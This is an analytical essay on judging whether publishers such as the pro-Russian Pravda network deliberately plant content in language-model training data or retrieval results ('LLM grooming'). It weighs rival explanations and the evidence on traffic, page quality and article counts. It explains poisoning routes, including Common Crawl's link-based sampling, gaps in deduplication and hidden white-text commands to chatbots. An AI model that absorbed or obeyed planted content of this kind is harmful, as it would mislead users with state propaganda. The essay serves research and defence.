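# Establishing intent behind suspected manipulation of AI training and retrieval data

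## How web content reaches language models, and what a claim of intent asserts

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers take much of the training text from the public web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Anyone with a website can therefore try to get their text into a model's training data or search results, and an industry already sells help with this.

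Propaganda or advertising copy in a chatbot's answers or in a training corpus is weak evidence on its own that somebody planted it there for the model to absorb, because pages written for human readers and pages written for models get there in much the same way. Investigators who find such text often conclude that it was planted, which is a claim about somebody's purpose.

### From a web page to an answer

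A news article on a small website can reach a chatbot through training data, the text a model learns from before release. Collecting this text begins with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects material for training. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that releases a new crawl of roughly two billion web pages every month. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which 64% of 47 language models had used filtered Common Crawl data. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, such data made up over 80% of the training text.

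Common Crawl cannot copy the whole web, so it samples addresses from each domain. It decides how many to sample by ranking domains by harmonic centrality, as Hugo and Nagel (2023) explain in a mailing-list exchange titled *Mixture of questions*. Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain is to the rest of the web by adding up 1/d for every other domain, where d is the number of link hops between the two. An article on a site that nobody links to may therefore never enter the archive. A page's design can also keep its text out. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of the archive by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, covers Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms whose websites pass on state media content. Many of their pages load the text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, and the archived copies that DFRLab spot-checked contained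 no article text.

Developers then cut the raw archive down. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team behind the open model Olmo started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They extracted the text, discarded documents full of repetition or stock spam phrases, kept only those with English text, and removed exact duplicates, then near-duplicates. *K2-V2* (2025) lists much the same steps for another open model, along with filtering by web address and removing personal information.

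Deduplication matters to anyone trying to sway a model by volume. If forty sites carry our article word for word, Olmo's first pass leaves one copy. Other developers are less strict. FineWeb, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, removes duplicates only within each crawl. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb's English and multilingual versions. They put the figure at 58 million when repeats across crawls are also removed.

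Training on the text that survives filtering adjusts the model's internal numbers rather than storing the text, but the model can still reproduce some passages word for word. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost verbatim. In the same test, the model reproduced nothing from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab inferred that archived text does not always end up in the model. That seems right, but the test cannot distinguish text that Meta filtered out from text that the model learned from without memorising.

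Our article can also reach a model by retrieval, in which the system looks up pages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Google describes its version in a 2026 guide for website owners. The model turns the user's question into several related searches (a question about a weedy lawn might produce "best herbicides for lawns"). Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from its ordinary search index, and the model uses them to write an answer with links. A page that Google has not indexed cannot appear. OpenAI has a separate crawler for search, OAI-SearchBot, and a third program that opens pages live at a user's request.

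Companies can undo the damage more easily when a text reaches a model through retrieval than through training. They can block a domain from retrieval at any time, but DFRLab argues that once a model has learned from a text, the only fix is to retrain it.

### What the routes share with web search

Much of this machinery predates chatbots. Search and training crawlers both follow links, and both can consult a site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, and its sitemap, which lists its pages. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both the company's search crawler and its training crawler.

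Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping them so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat them. The two overlap heavily. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's position that optimising for AI search is "still SEO". Google has its own reasons to discourage a separate market for GEO tricks, but preliminary findings by the marketer Brie Moreau, relayed by Burns, also suggest an overlap. They put the probability that AI systems cite a page at 46–48% if it ranks first on Google and 19–20% if it ranks tenth. The overlap extends to training data, because links that a site owner collects to rank higher on Google can also move the site up Common Crawl's queue. However, Common Crawl's *cc-webgraph-statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to game than PageRank, the better-known link measure.

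An investigator who finds a site with an open robots.txt, a full sitemap, plenty of inbound links and thousands of pages on narrow topics can't tell from those features alone whether its builder hoped to reach people through Google or to reach a language model.

### The Pravda network

A group of pro-Russian websites made this a public argument. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described at least 193 of them in *Portal Kombat* (2024). The sites aimed at Western countries had "pravda", Russian for "truth", in their addresses and became known as the Pravda network. They produce nothing original. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where needed. Five such sites published 152,464 articles in under three months of 2023. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network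 Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) found the network expanding within weeks of VIGINUM's report, and the network has since added sites for countries in Africa, Asia and North America.

Material from the Pravda network also spreads through other sites that cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A developer who blocked every Pravda domain would still collect, through Wikipedia, any material its editors had drawn from those links.

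Accounts of the network's purpose have changed more than the network has. VIGINUM thought the main objective was to present Russia's war favourably and denigrate Ukraine. It listed search engine optimisation among the means of reaching a wide audience, but did not mention language models in its statement of purpose. On 24 February 2025, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) described the aims as reaching a wider audience and getting around sanctions. Two days later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network's operators may have built it to flood language models, based on its size and its neglect of human visitors.

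The American Sunlight Project uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing content in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. It says "malign intent" separates grooming from ordinary web promotion. An older term, data poisoning, means deliberately placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Writers disagree on how the two relate. The American Sunlight Project treats grooming as similar to poisoning but more covert. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a form of poisoning, and an article from the University of Technology Sydney (2025) uses the terms interchangeably and applies them to search as well as training. In all of these uses, "grooming" implies an aim, so an investigator who has found only text but reports "grooming" is also making a claim about intent.

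### Three questions

Three questions tend to get answered together in this field, and they need separate evidence.

Attribution identifies who published the content. VIGINUM linked the Pravda sites to an older set of Russian-language portals through neighbouring server addresses, shared page templates and an identical browser icon. It had high confidence that both belonged to one infrastructure. Riddle Russia places the operator in Crimea. An investigator could be certain of all this and still not know what effect, if any, the operator intended to have on chatbots.

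The second question is what the content was for. Intent here means aiming to influence language models, not merely foreseeing that they might pick up the content.

The third question is whether it worked, but success is weak evidence of purpose. DFRLab got Llama to recite the phone numbers of companies whose press releases had appeared on Glassbridge-linked sites, and those companies were presumably hoping for customers. Failure doesn't rule out intent either, since deliberate attempts can fail. Data voids, topics on which little reliable material exists, complicate the question further because searches on them return whatever is available. Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and grooming as competing explanations when a chatbot cites a Pravda site. A void explains why the chatbot cited the page, but not why anyone wrote it. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), an editor at the misinformation-tracking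 company NewsGuard, argues that propagandists fill such gaps on purpose.

### A ladder of claims

Statements about a suspected campaign come in rising strengths:

1. The content is in the data, whether a training corpus or a search index.
2. Models repeat it.
3. The publisher knew that this could happen.
4. The publisher wanted it to happen.
5. Influencing models was the publisher's main aim.

An outsider can check the first two without knowing anything about the publisher. Li and colleagues did both for state media. In FineWeb's multilingual data, state-funded or public outlets supply 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 6.4% of all Scottish Gaelic ones. In a separate experiment on territorial disputes, giving a model text from a country's state media shifted its answers toward that country's claims. Neither result is strong evidence of motive. The Scottish Gaelic pages come from editorially independent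 public broadcasters, which have an obvious reason to publish in Gaelic. Even a sharp rise in share can happen without manipulation by the publishers. Among state media pages in the English data, the share from government-controlled outlets reached 93% by 2025, but Li and colleagues trace the last jump mainly to independent outlets blocking crawlers, while the controlled outlets changed far less.

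The second claim is hard to establish for the Pravda network because the network only reposts material, so a chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have got it from RT or a Telegram channel. NewsGuard's May 2025 audit found that some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation sourced from other propaganda outlets.

The third claim, knowledge, is easy to establish for recent years. By the spring of 2025, the press had covered LLM grooming so widely that an operator of the Pravda network who kept publishing could hardly have missed the idea. But every newspaper that leaves its site open to GPTBot also knows where its articles may end up, so the fourth claim requires evidence that the publisher valued that result, such as an instruction, a payment, or a design choice that makes no sense otherwise. The fifth claim requires still more evidence because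 it compares motives. An operator might want search traffic most, then a bigger budget from a patron, then some influence on chatbots. The American Sunlight Project judged that the network's most likely intended audience was "automated", but it included search engine crawlers in that category, and a page built to attract those crawlers is usually meant for the person searching.

A higher claim on the ladder can be true even when a lower one is false. For example, a publisher can want to influence models and fail, which makes the fourth claim true and the second false. But proving a lower claim never by itself proves a higher one.

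DFRLab's April 2026 audit opens with the fourth claim, intent, calling the Pravda network "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain language models, but it then measures only the first, presence. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of an archive of billions. DFRLab could not test whether any model had memorised them, because Llama 3.1's training data stops in December 2023, before most of the material existed. It partly credits the rise to the site's robots.txt and sitemap, but those are standard for a site that wants to appear in search results. The first claim is well supported, which is useful to anyone filtering training data. The second, memorisation, went untested for the Pravda material, and the fourth rests on what the lab believed before it counted the pages.

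Wording can also become stronger in the same way without any new measurement. In its March 2026 threat report, the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), writes that Portal Kombat "is suspected of" LLM grooming, while in the foreword the EU's foreign policy chief writes that models "are even being 'groomed'". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by a language model's developers, cites the American Sunlight Project and NewsGuard for the statement that the network's "apparent primary objective" is to flood training data, which is the fifth claim. The American Sunlight Project had named a different top objective, duplicating pro-Russian content as widely as possible, and had offered grooming as one of three motives that could all be true at once.

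## Stating the claim and the rival explanations

The claim that "the Pravda network is grooming language models" is too vague to test. Low human traffic to the sites would seem to support it, but high traffic wouldn't count against it, because the network could be targeting people as well as models. An investigator therefore has to state the claim so that some possible finding would count against it, by specifying who aimed to influence models, when they had that aim, which route into the model they intended to use, and how much the aim mattered relative to their others.

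### Writing a claim that evidence could count against

It is unclear who is behind the Pravda sites. VIGINUM traced them to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea run by Yevgeny Shevchenko, but suggested that TigerWeb may work for a client that VIGINUM could not identify. The two could have different aims, since TigerWeb might only want to be paid while its client wants to reach readers or chatbots. DFRLab found an online review by crimea-news.com, which said it had ordered a Crimean news aggregator from TigerWeb. But VIGINUM lists crimea-news.com among the portals Shevchenko was running before he founded the company, so the review may just be an advertisement.

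The target can be training data, retrieval or both. Copies in Common Crawl are relevant to a claim about training, while a high position in a search index is relevant to one about retrieval. In a passage quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard accuses the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, which is a claim about retrieval. The American Sunlight Project worried mostly about training datasets. Meduza presents the two as agreeing, and its headline mentions only training data, but evidence for one claim may not support the other.

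The period matters because aims change. The American Sunlight Project suggested that the network was designed from the start, or "custom-built", to flood models, and pointed out that it appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. But VIGINUM found a nearly identical template on sister sites from April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which counts against that suggestion. It doesn't count against the claim that the operators adopted the aim in 2025, perhaps after reading about it in the Western press.

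Finally, influencing models could be the operators' only aim, their main aim or one of several. NewsGuard comes close to claiming it is the only aim when it says the network works by affecting models "rather than by targeting human readers". Good evidence that the operators try to attract human readers would refute the claim that it is their only aim. The claim that it is one of several aims is much harder to refute and much more likely to be true.

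A testable version of the claim might read, "Since March 2025, whoever commissions the Pravda sites has kept them running partly so that chatbots will retrieve their articles." A leaked plan from that period with targets for visits and links but no mention of chatbots would be strong evidence against it.

### The rivals

The simplest alternative is that the operators want human readers. VIGINUM took this view, citing how carefully they matched sources to each locality. The American Sunlight Project objects that anyone who wanted readers would have built a search box and done some marketing. This objection is fair, but it assumes the operators are competent. VIGINUM describes the automation as having "a low degree of rigor". On the French site, translation software turned the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, into "The Column". Operators who let such errors through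 may want readers and still not bother to build a search box.

VIGINUM also offers a related explanation, that the operators want to rank in search engines. The French Pravda site did not appear among the first results when VIGINUM searched for "France Ukraine", but it was the top Google result for "leader palestine syndicate" in October 2023. Search marketers call such narrow queries long-tail keywords. TigerWeb sells this kind of work and claims on its website to lift sites to the top of Google or Yandex, the Russian search engine. A long-tail strategy produces a huge number of pages that each get a handful of visits, so it would explain much of what people find suspicious about the network.

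The American Sunlight Project itself proposed saturation, in which the operators fill the web with their material so that other people quote it. It connects this with the illusory truth effect, in which people believe a claim more after seeing it repeated, particularly by seemingly separate sources. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, found that 919 outside sites had linked to Pravda articles in the year to July 2025. Of the 303 English-language sites it reviewed, 81% treated the articles as credible. The links also help the articles rank in search results. So saturation works to some extent, though the operators may not have planned it.

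The Pravda network's real audience may be whoever funds it. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. In Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, the same researchers mention a view that the network's aim was "performative", meant to signal Russian influence to Western observers. Funders in Moscow and observers in the West are different audiences, but impressing one helps to impress the other. Margarita Simonyan, who runs RT, cites Western research as proof of her channel's reach. On a Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, described a "weird constructivist feedback loop" in which fear of influence operations helps to bring more of them into being. Alarm about LLM grooming could therefore be a reason to keep the sites running. None of this is direct evidence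 about the Pravda operators, whose budget nobody outside has seen.

The network could also be an old automated design that nobody has switched off. VIGINUM does not argue this, but its history of the network provides most of the evidence for it. Somebody registered 25 of the older sites on 2 December 2013 at intervals of under three minutes, and another 30 within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. These people were mass-producing news portals long before there was a popular chatbot to influence. But inertia can't explain why somebody added sites for Western countries in 2023 and later added an English option to most of the non-English sites. VIGINUM also reads the change in editorial line after Russia invaded Ukraine as clearly intentional, though the automated system could still be left over from an earlier purpose.

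The last rival explanation is that the publisher foresaw an influence on models without seeking it. The American Sunlight Project allowed for this when it rated the risk of the material entering models as very high "regardless of intent". *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, reached a similar position by examining 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Russian-language answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states far more often than Latvian-language answers did, but the rate did not rise before the vote. The researchers concluded that the assistants' retrieval practices, rather than coordinated interference, explained most of the difference. The flat rate is decent evidence against a successful pre-election push, but weak evidence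 against a steady effort that began years earlier or one that failed.

Data voids do not belong on the list of rival explanations, because a publisher can deliberately target one. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes LLM grooming as something hostile states may attempt by targeting data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, adds that adversaries can also create the voids.

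### What each explanation predicts

The table gives rough expectations, assuming a reasonably competent publisher. The bottom row is worth reading first because it shows an observation that fits every explanation and so can't be used to choose between them.

| Explanation | Traffic | Page design | Timing | Topics | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing models | Human visits don't matter; crawler visits do | Text that crawlers can read; perhaps features no human would use | Starts or changes after chatbots spread, or when AI companies change their crawlers | Questions people put to chatbots, especially poorly covered ones | Tasks, budgets or tests that name chatbots |
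| Reaching human readers | Growing visits, or efforts to fix low ones | Easy navigation, branding, a working search box | Follows news and elections | Whatever the target readers care about | Targets for visits, shares and subscribers |
| Ranking in search engines | Mostly from search, spread thinly over many pages | Sitemaps, keywords, internal links | Follows trending searches and changes to ranking rules | Narrow queries with little competition | Keyword lists and ranking reports |
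| Saturating the web | Few direct visits, many outside links | Many copies, many languages, easy to quote | Steady, with bursts around big events | Subjects on which writers and editors need sources | Counts of citations and pickups |
| Impressing paymasters | Unimportant, or artificially inflated | Cheap pages, many sites | Bursts before reports and budget rounds | The patron's interests, even where no local reader shares them | Output quotas and clippings of alarmed press coverage |
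| Old automated design | Low, with no reaction from the operator | Inherited template, errors left alone | Starts before chatbots and carries on unchanged | Whatever the copied sources post | Maintenance tasks, or nothing about aims |
| Influence foreseen, not sought | Depends on the real aim | Depends on the real aim; nothing made only for models | No reaction to news about AI | Depends on the real aim | AI mentioned as a side effect, with no target or budget |
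| **Does it separate them?** | Heavy readership favours human readers; low traffic fits nearly everything | Ordinary search features fit all; features useful only to a model separate well | An early start counts against "built for models"; steady output fits all | Pro-Russian topics fit all; a match with known gaps in chatbot answers would help a little | Yes, better than anything else |

Low traffic is weak evidence that a publisher wasn't trying to reach readers, because many people try and fail. The table has no column for volume because a huge output is consistent with every row.

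The table also leaves out what chatbots say in tests. Alyukov and colleagues argue in Al Jazeera that if the network were grooming AI, chatbots would refer to it in answers to both general and specific questions. They found such references almost entirely in answers to narrow questions. But broad coverage would be expected if an operator had successfully groomed a whole model. An operator who tried and failed, or who targeted only obscure topics, would produce the pattern they found.

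### Purpose, knowledge and mixed motives

Criminal law has long separated what people want from what they merely expect. Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, makes this distinction. A person acts purposely with respect to a result if it is their "conscious object" to cause it. They act knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it. Someone who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result is only reckless.

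In *Mortensen v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court distinguished the purpose of a trip from its foreseeable result. A couple who ran a brothel in Nebraska took two of their employees on holiday to Utah and drove them home, where the women went back to work. Prosecutors charged the couple with transporting women across state lines for the purpose of prostitution. The Court overturned the convictions because the purpose of the trip was a holiday, even though the couple must have known the women would return to prostitution afterward.

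By these definitions, the Pravda operators' state of mind depends on which result we ask about. Anyone who runs a large site that is open to crawlers can be practically certain that some AI company will copy part of it, so the operators know their content will be copied. They can't be practically certain that any chatbot will change its answers, because filters, deduplication and blocklists may keep the content out. An operator who sees that answers might change and is indifferent is at most reckless about that result. English murder law lets juries find intention where a defendant foresaw death or serious injury as virtually certain, but even that wider rule would not cover an operator who only thought the answers might change.

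A single act can also have several purposes. US appeals courts have upheld convictions under the statute used against the Mortensens where the illegal purpose was one of several. Influence work normally has more than one purpose, because the same article can serve several aims at almost no extra cost, and a contractor can bill for each.

The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates a leaked planning file from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works for the Kremlin and has no known role in running the Pravda sites. One project, a German "knowledge base" that is in effect an altered copy of Wikipedia, bundles AI training with other work. Its monthly targets include 100 edited articles, 200 items of search engine promotion, and 500 instances of "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani,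 2026) reports that European officials and researchers believed the leaked files were genuine.

The aim of influencing models is explicit here and has its own line in the plan, next to search. But every target is a count of output, as the paymaster explanation predicts. The agency may have added the AI line because AI impresses clients. Both motives can be real, and we can't tell from the plan which mattered more. The US firm Clock Tower X's contract for the Israeli government is similarly mixed, combining social media content for young people with websites meant to shape chatbot answers.

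Most investigations, then, would do better to ask whether influencing models was one of the publisher's aims than whether it was the main aim. This is also easier to answer, because investigators don't have to rank motives that the publisher may never have ranked.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses for problems like this. He thought analysts tend to pick the explanation that looks right and then collect support for it. In his eight-step method, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), analysts compare several explanations at once.

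1. **List the hypotheses**, preferably with people who disagree. The American Sunlight Project did list three motives for the Pravda network, but neither inherited software nor cheap work for a paymaster was among them, and both would explain the bad pages.
2. **List the evidence and arguments** for and against each hypothesis, including things that ought to be there and are not. If the operators wanted readers, for instance, where is the advertising?
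3. **Draw a matrix**, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. A fever tells a doctor that the patient is ill, but not which illness it is.
4. **Refine the matrix.** Reword or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that fits all of them. The network's volume goes here.
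5. **Try to reject each hypothesis**, working down the columns. The best candidate is usually the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most for it.
6. **Check what the conclusion depends on.** If it rests on two or three items, ask what happens if one of them is wrong. The case for grooming leans on estimates of visitor numbers and on the judgement that bad pages are deliberate.
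7. **Report how likely all the hypotheses are**, including the losers.
8. **Say in advance what would change the conclusion.** If the Pravda sites began to block AI crawlers while staying open to Google's search crawler, the grooming explanation would be in trouble.

The fifth step is the most useful for the Pravda network, because most of the evidence offered for grooming is also consistent with the rival explanations.

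The method has two serious weaknesses. It can only choose among the hypotheses on the list, and it favours vague ones. If the hypothesis with the least evidence against it wins, one that predicts almost nothing will do very well. Most of the predictions of "Influence foreseen, not sought" depend on what the real aim was, and the paymaster explanation can fit almost any behaviour, so both will survive a matrix whether or not they are true. An investigator should ask what each surviving hypothesis ruled out.

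Marking evidence only as "consistent" or "inconsistent" also hides differences of degree and makes double counting easy. For example, few visits, short visits and few Telegram followers are mostly one fact about a small audience, but an analyst could count them as three items. Putting numbers on the evidence can fix some of this, but the analyst then has to defend the numbers.

Heuer's matrix works best when only one hypothesis can be true, but here several probably are, because motives can be mixed. Analysts can run a separate matrix for each motive, comparing "this was among the aims" with "it was not", or add the likely combinations of motives as columns, though the number of columns grows quickly.

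Tests on working analysts have also been discouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with a known answer. Those trained in it did not follow all the steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The matrix is still a good way to show readers which rivals an investigator considered, but its use is a poor reason to trust the investigator's conclusion.

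### When optimisation becomes manipulation

Establishing that someone aimed to influence models would not by itself show that they did anything wrong. Charities, ministries and shoe companies also want chatbots to repeat their narratives, and the American Sunlight Project's phrase "malign intent" leaves open what makes an intent malign.

One sign of manipulation is that the publisher posts false material. Baker and Bengani describe a site, hosted at an internet address that appears in the leaked files, with what looks like a copy of Russian Wikipedia's page on the Armenian diaspora. The copy leaves out references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. A reader who took it for an encyclopedia would be misinformed, and a model that drew on it might give misleading answers. But falsehood can't be the only test, because a page can mislead with true sentences and honest publishers make mistakes.

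Another sign is concealed sponsorship. The Social Design Agency's plan includes a fake think tank, and it lists "technical work on concealment" among the jobs under way. Concealment matters because readers and AI systems may discount a government's account of itself if they know its source. But an investigator has to check whether the publisher hid its affiliation or an AI assistant left it out. In the Latvian study, most citations of hostile-state sources went to overt Russian state media and institutions, and the assistants rarely identified them as state-affiliated.

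The clearest sign of manipulation is an instruction hidden from human readers, such as a command for chatbots to recommend a product, written in white text on a white background. This is manipulation even if the product is excellent and the company's name is at the top of the page, because the publisher is trying to instruct the model without the user's knowledge.

None of these signs depends on whether the publisher was thinking about language models. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engine developers work with reputable news organisations to fill data voids before disinformation does, partly to improve what chatbots retrieve. That recommendation aims to influence models, and hardly anyone would object to it. If the Pravda operators had never heard of ChatGPT, the false stories on their sites would still deceive readers. The Social Design Agency's altered encyclopedias would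 still be manipulative without the line about "training" AI platforms. An investigator can use that line to learn whom the agency hoped to reach and decide who needs to be warned.

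## Evidence from a site's audience, quality, volume and history

The case that the Pravda network is grooming LLMs rests largely on a report the American Sunlight Project published in February 2025. Its researchers had no leaked plan or contract, so they inferred intent from the sites themselves. They argued that the operators can't care much about human readers, because hardly anyone visits the sites and the pages are unpleasant to use. Yet the sites publish millions of articles, many of them copies of one another, and they appeared soon after ChatGPT did, so the researchers concluded that the most likely audience is automated.

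An operation that wanted human readers but was cheap, careless or unsuccessful might look much the same from outside.

### Few visitors

The report's best-known figure is Similarweb's estimate that the network's US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. DFRLab first saw the site's address on 4 November 2024, so December was its second month online, when a new site rarely has many readers. The American Sunlight Project cites the figure as a sign that traffic stayed low even though the network's oldest domains were nearly two years old, but the US site was not one of those domains.

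The older sites drew more traffic. According to Similarweb figures cited by VIGINUM, the five original Pravda sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, five months after their launch, ranging from 10,700 for the French site to 55,000 for the Spanish one. These audiences were small for sites that each published hundreds of articles a day, but even the French site had eleven times the traffic that the US site had a year later.

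Euromaidan Press, in *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*, later gave the same number, 955, as the average number of monthly unique visitors to Pravda-en.com, which is a different site and a different measure. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error by Euromaidan Press or an earlier source seems more likely.

The network's social media accounts also had few followers. The American Sunlight Project found 67 Telegram channels with a median of 8 subscribers, and only eight channels had more than 30. On X, it found 12 working accounts with a median of 20 followers, and all 12 followed each other. Another 29 accounts were suspended or otherwise not working, which limits an audience regardless of the owner's intent.

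These accounts are evidence against the theory that the operators don't want human readers. They wouldn't need 67 Telegram channels just to get text into a training corpus. Accounts that follow each other look like a weak attempt to seem popular, and the researchers also saw signs that the network was trying to establish itself on Bluesky. They found no evidence of active efforts to grow the audience, but VIGINUM had already reported some. From October 2023, 304 automated X accounts from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, shared six links to Pravda articles. The Pravda operators may not have asked for this help, but somebody was trying to get people to read the articles.

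TigerWeb, the Crimean company behind the sites, could also attract readers when it tried. Its crimea-news.com was among its most visited sites, with its own YouTube channel and more than 16,000 followers on the Russian network VK. TigerWeb may not have tried to build an audience for the other sites because it had no use for one. Or it may have looked after its local site and done the minimum on dozens of foreign ones for a client.

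Before anyone had proposed the grooming theory, EDMO suggested that the same lack of impact might mean the operation was simply weak, or was a "dummy" meant to test how European authorities would react. The grooming theory also predicts low traffic. Clock Tower X's websites, which the firm created partly to influence chatbots, had few visitors too.

### Bad pages

The American Sunlight Project reports that the sites have no search function, that photos and videos overlap, and that the home pages often stop loading articles as the visitor scrolls. On the Taiwanese site, an article about the BRICS group of countries calls it "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian spelling.

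These faults support the grooming theory only if they are more likely on a site meant for language models than on a neglected site meant for people. A missing search box is only weak evidence, because models don't need one but neglected sites often lack one too. The other faults would hinder grooming, because a page that stops loading its list of articles gives a crawler fewer links to follow, and mistranslated text is more likely to fail a developer's quality filter. The faults suggest that nobody checks the pages for either audience.

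A low budget explains this better than a lack of skill. VIGINUM notes that TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, came second in his region in a 2020 Russian competition for web developers. The American Sunlight Project points out that Russia has spent heavily to reach human audiences elsewhere, as when RT funded Tenet Media in the United States. That doesn't rule out a low budget here, because a government can pay for one expensive operation and several cheap ones.

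The operators have also improved some pages in ways that only people would notice. They gave a sister site, dnr-news, a modern design in 2022 and added two named editors with contact details in 2024, which DFRLab read as an attempt to look more professional. Editors' names don't help a crawler, although a developer's filter might conceivably favor pages that have them. Because dnr-news serves the Donbas, these changes are better evidence of the operators' habits than of the Western sites' purpose.

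### Counting the articles

The report estimates that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, based on a random sample of ten sites. Researchers counted the articles each site published in 48 hours, mostly in late January 2025: 5, 12, 151, 3, 81, 28, 336, 19, 387 and 1,112. The total was 2,134, an average of 213.4 per site. They multiplied this average by the 97 sites in the network and scaled the result up to a year.

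The report multiplies 213.4 by 97 and gives 20,273 articles per 48 hours, but the product is about 20,700. The printed figure is what 95 sites would produce. This 2% error matters far less than the choice of sites.

| Calculation | Network total per 48 hours | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 20,273 | 3.7 million |
| Mean of ten sites × 97 | 20,700 | 3.8 million |
| Mean without the Serbian-language site × 97 | 11,015 | 2.0 million |
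| Median of ten sites × 97 | 5,287 | 1.0 million |
| US site counted separately, the other 96 at the mean | 23,960 | 4.4 million |

The Serbian-language site published 52% of the articles in the sample, and leaving it out cuts the estimate almost in half. If the draw had picked the US site instead of Guinea-Bissau's, the same method would have given an estimate of 9.9 million. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from below zero to roughly 450 articles per site, which implies an upper limit of about 8 million a year. That formula is unreliable for data this skewed, but no formula can give a precise estimate from ten such uneven sites.

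The median site published about 27 articles a day. That figure describes a typical site but is unsuitable for estimating total output, because a few very busy sites produce most of it.

The American Sunlight Project thought its estimate was probably too low because the sample had missed some of the busiest sites. The US site alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The concern about the sample is fair, but that count began on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, when there was more American news than usual to copy.

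DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, an April 2025 analysis with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found more than 3.7 million articles in total, with the earliest country sites dating from the summer of 2023. It took its data from the interface that the sites use to load articles. *TildeOpen LLM* therefore can't be right that the network published over 3.6 million "in 2024 alone", unless the count missed many articles. The American Sunlight Project's press release had given a yearly rate of "at least 3 million", estimated from a sample taken in early 2025.

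The American Sunlight Project's estimate turned out to be about right as a rate for 2025, although its sample was too small to justify the figure. ISD put the total at between 5.8 and 6 million articles by November. If the two totals cover the same sites, the network added 2.1 to 2.3 million articles in seven months, or 3.6 to 3.9 million a year. *The Data Behind the Russian “Pravda” Disinformation Network*, a report by the media-monitoring company Sensika, examined 643,601 articles from three months of the previous winter. That is about 2.6 million a year, but it covers only 45 countries.

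The total of 3.6 million articles is weak evidence of how much anyone wanted them published, because copying and translating posts with software costs almost nothing. It would be much stronger evidence if journalists had written the articles.

How the articles are spread across the sites is more informative. Five of the ten sampled sites published fewer than 30 articles in two days, and Guinea-Bissau's published three. Publishing so few articles would be an odd way to flood a language model. The software probably sorts posts by the country they mention, and Russian channels seldom mention Guinea-Bissau. A nearly empty site does little for human readers either, but it lets an operator show a client that the network covers another country.

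### Copies that developers delete

Many of the articles are copies. The American Sunlight Project found identical English content on the sites for North Korea and Syria, and expected the new English option on most non-English sites to create more copies. It argued that a larger set of pro-Russian pages is more likely to end up in a model. In a footnote, it acknowledged that nobody outside the AI companies knew whether those companies removed duplicates.

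That remains true of many commercial models, but developers of open datasets had already described what they do. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists aggregators and mirrors among the sources of repeated text that deduplication is meant to remove.

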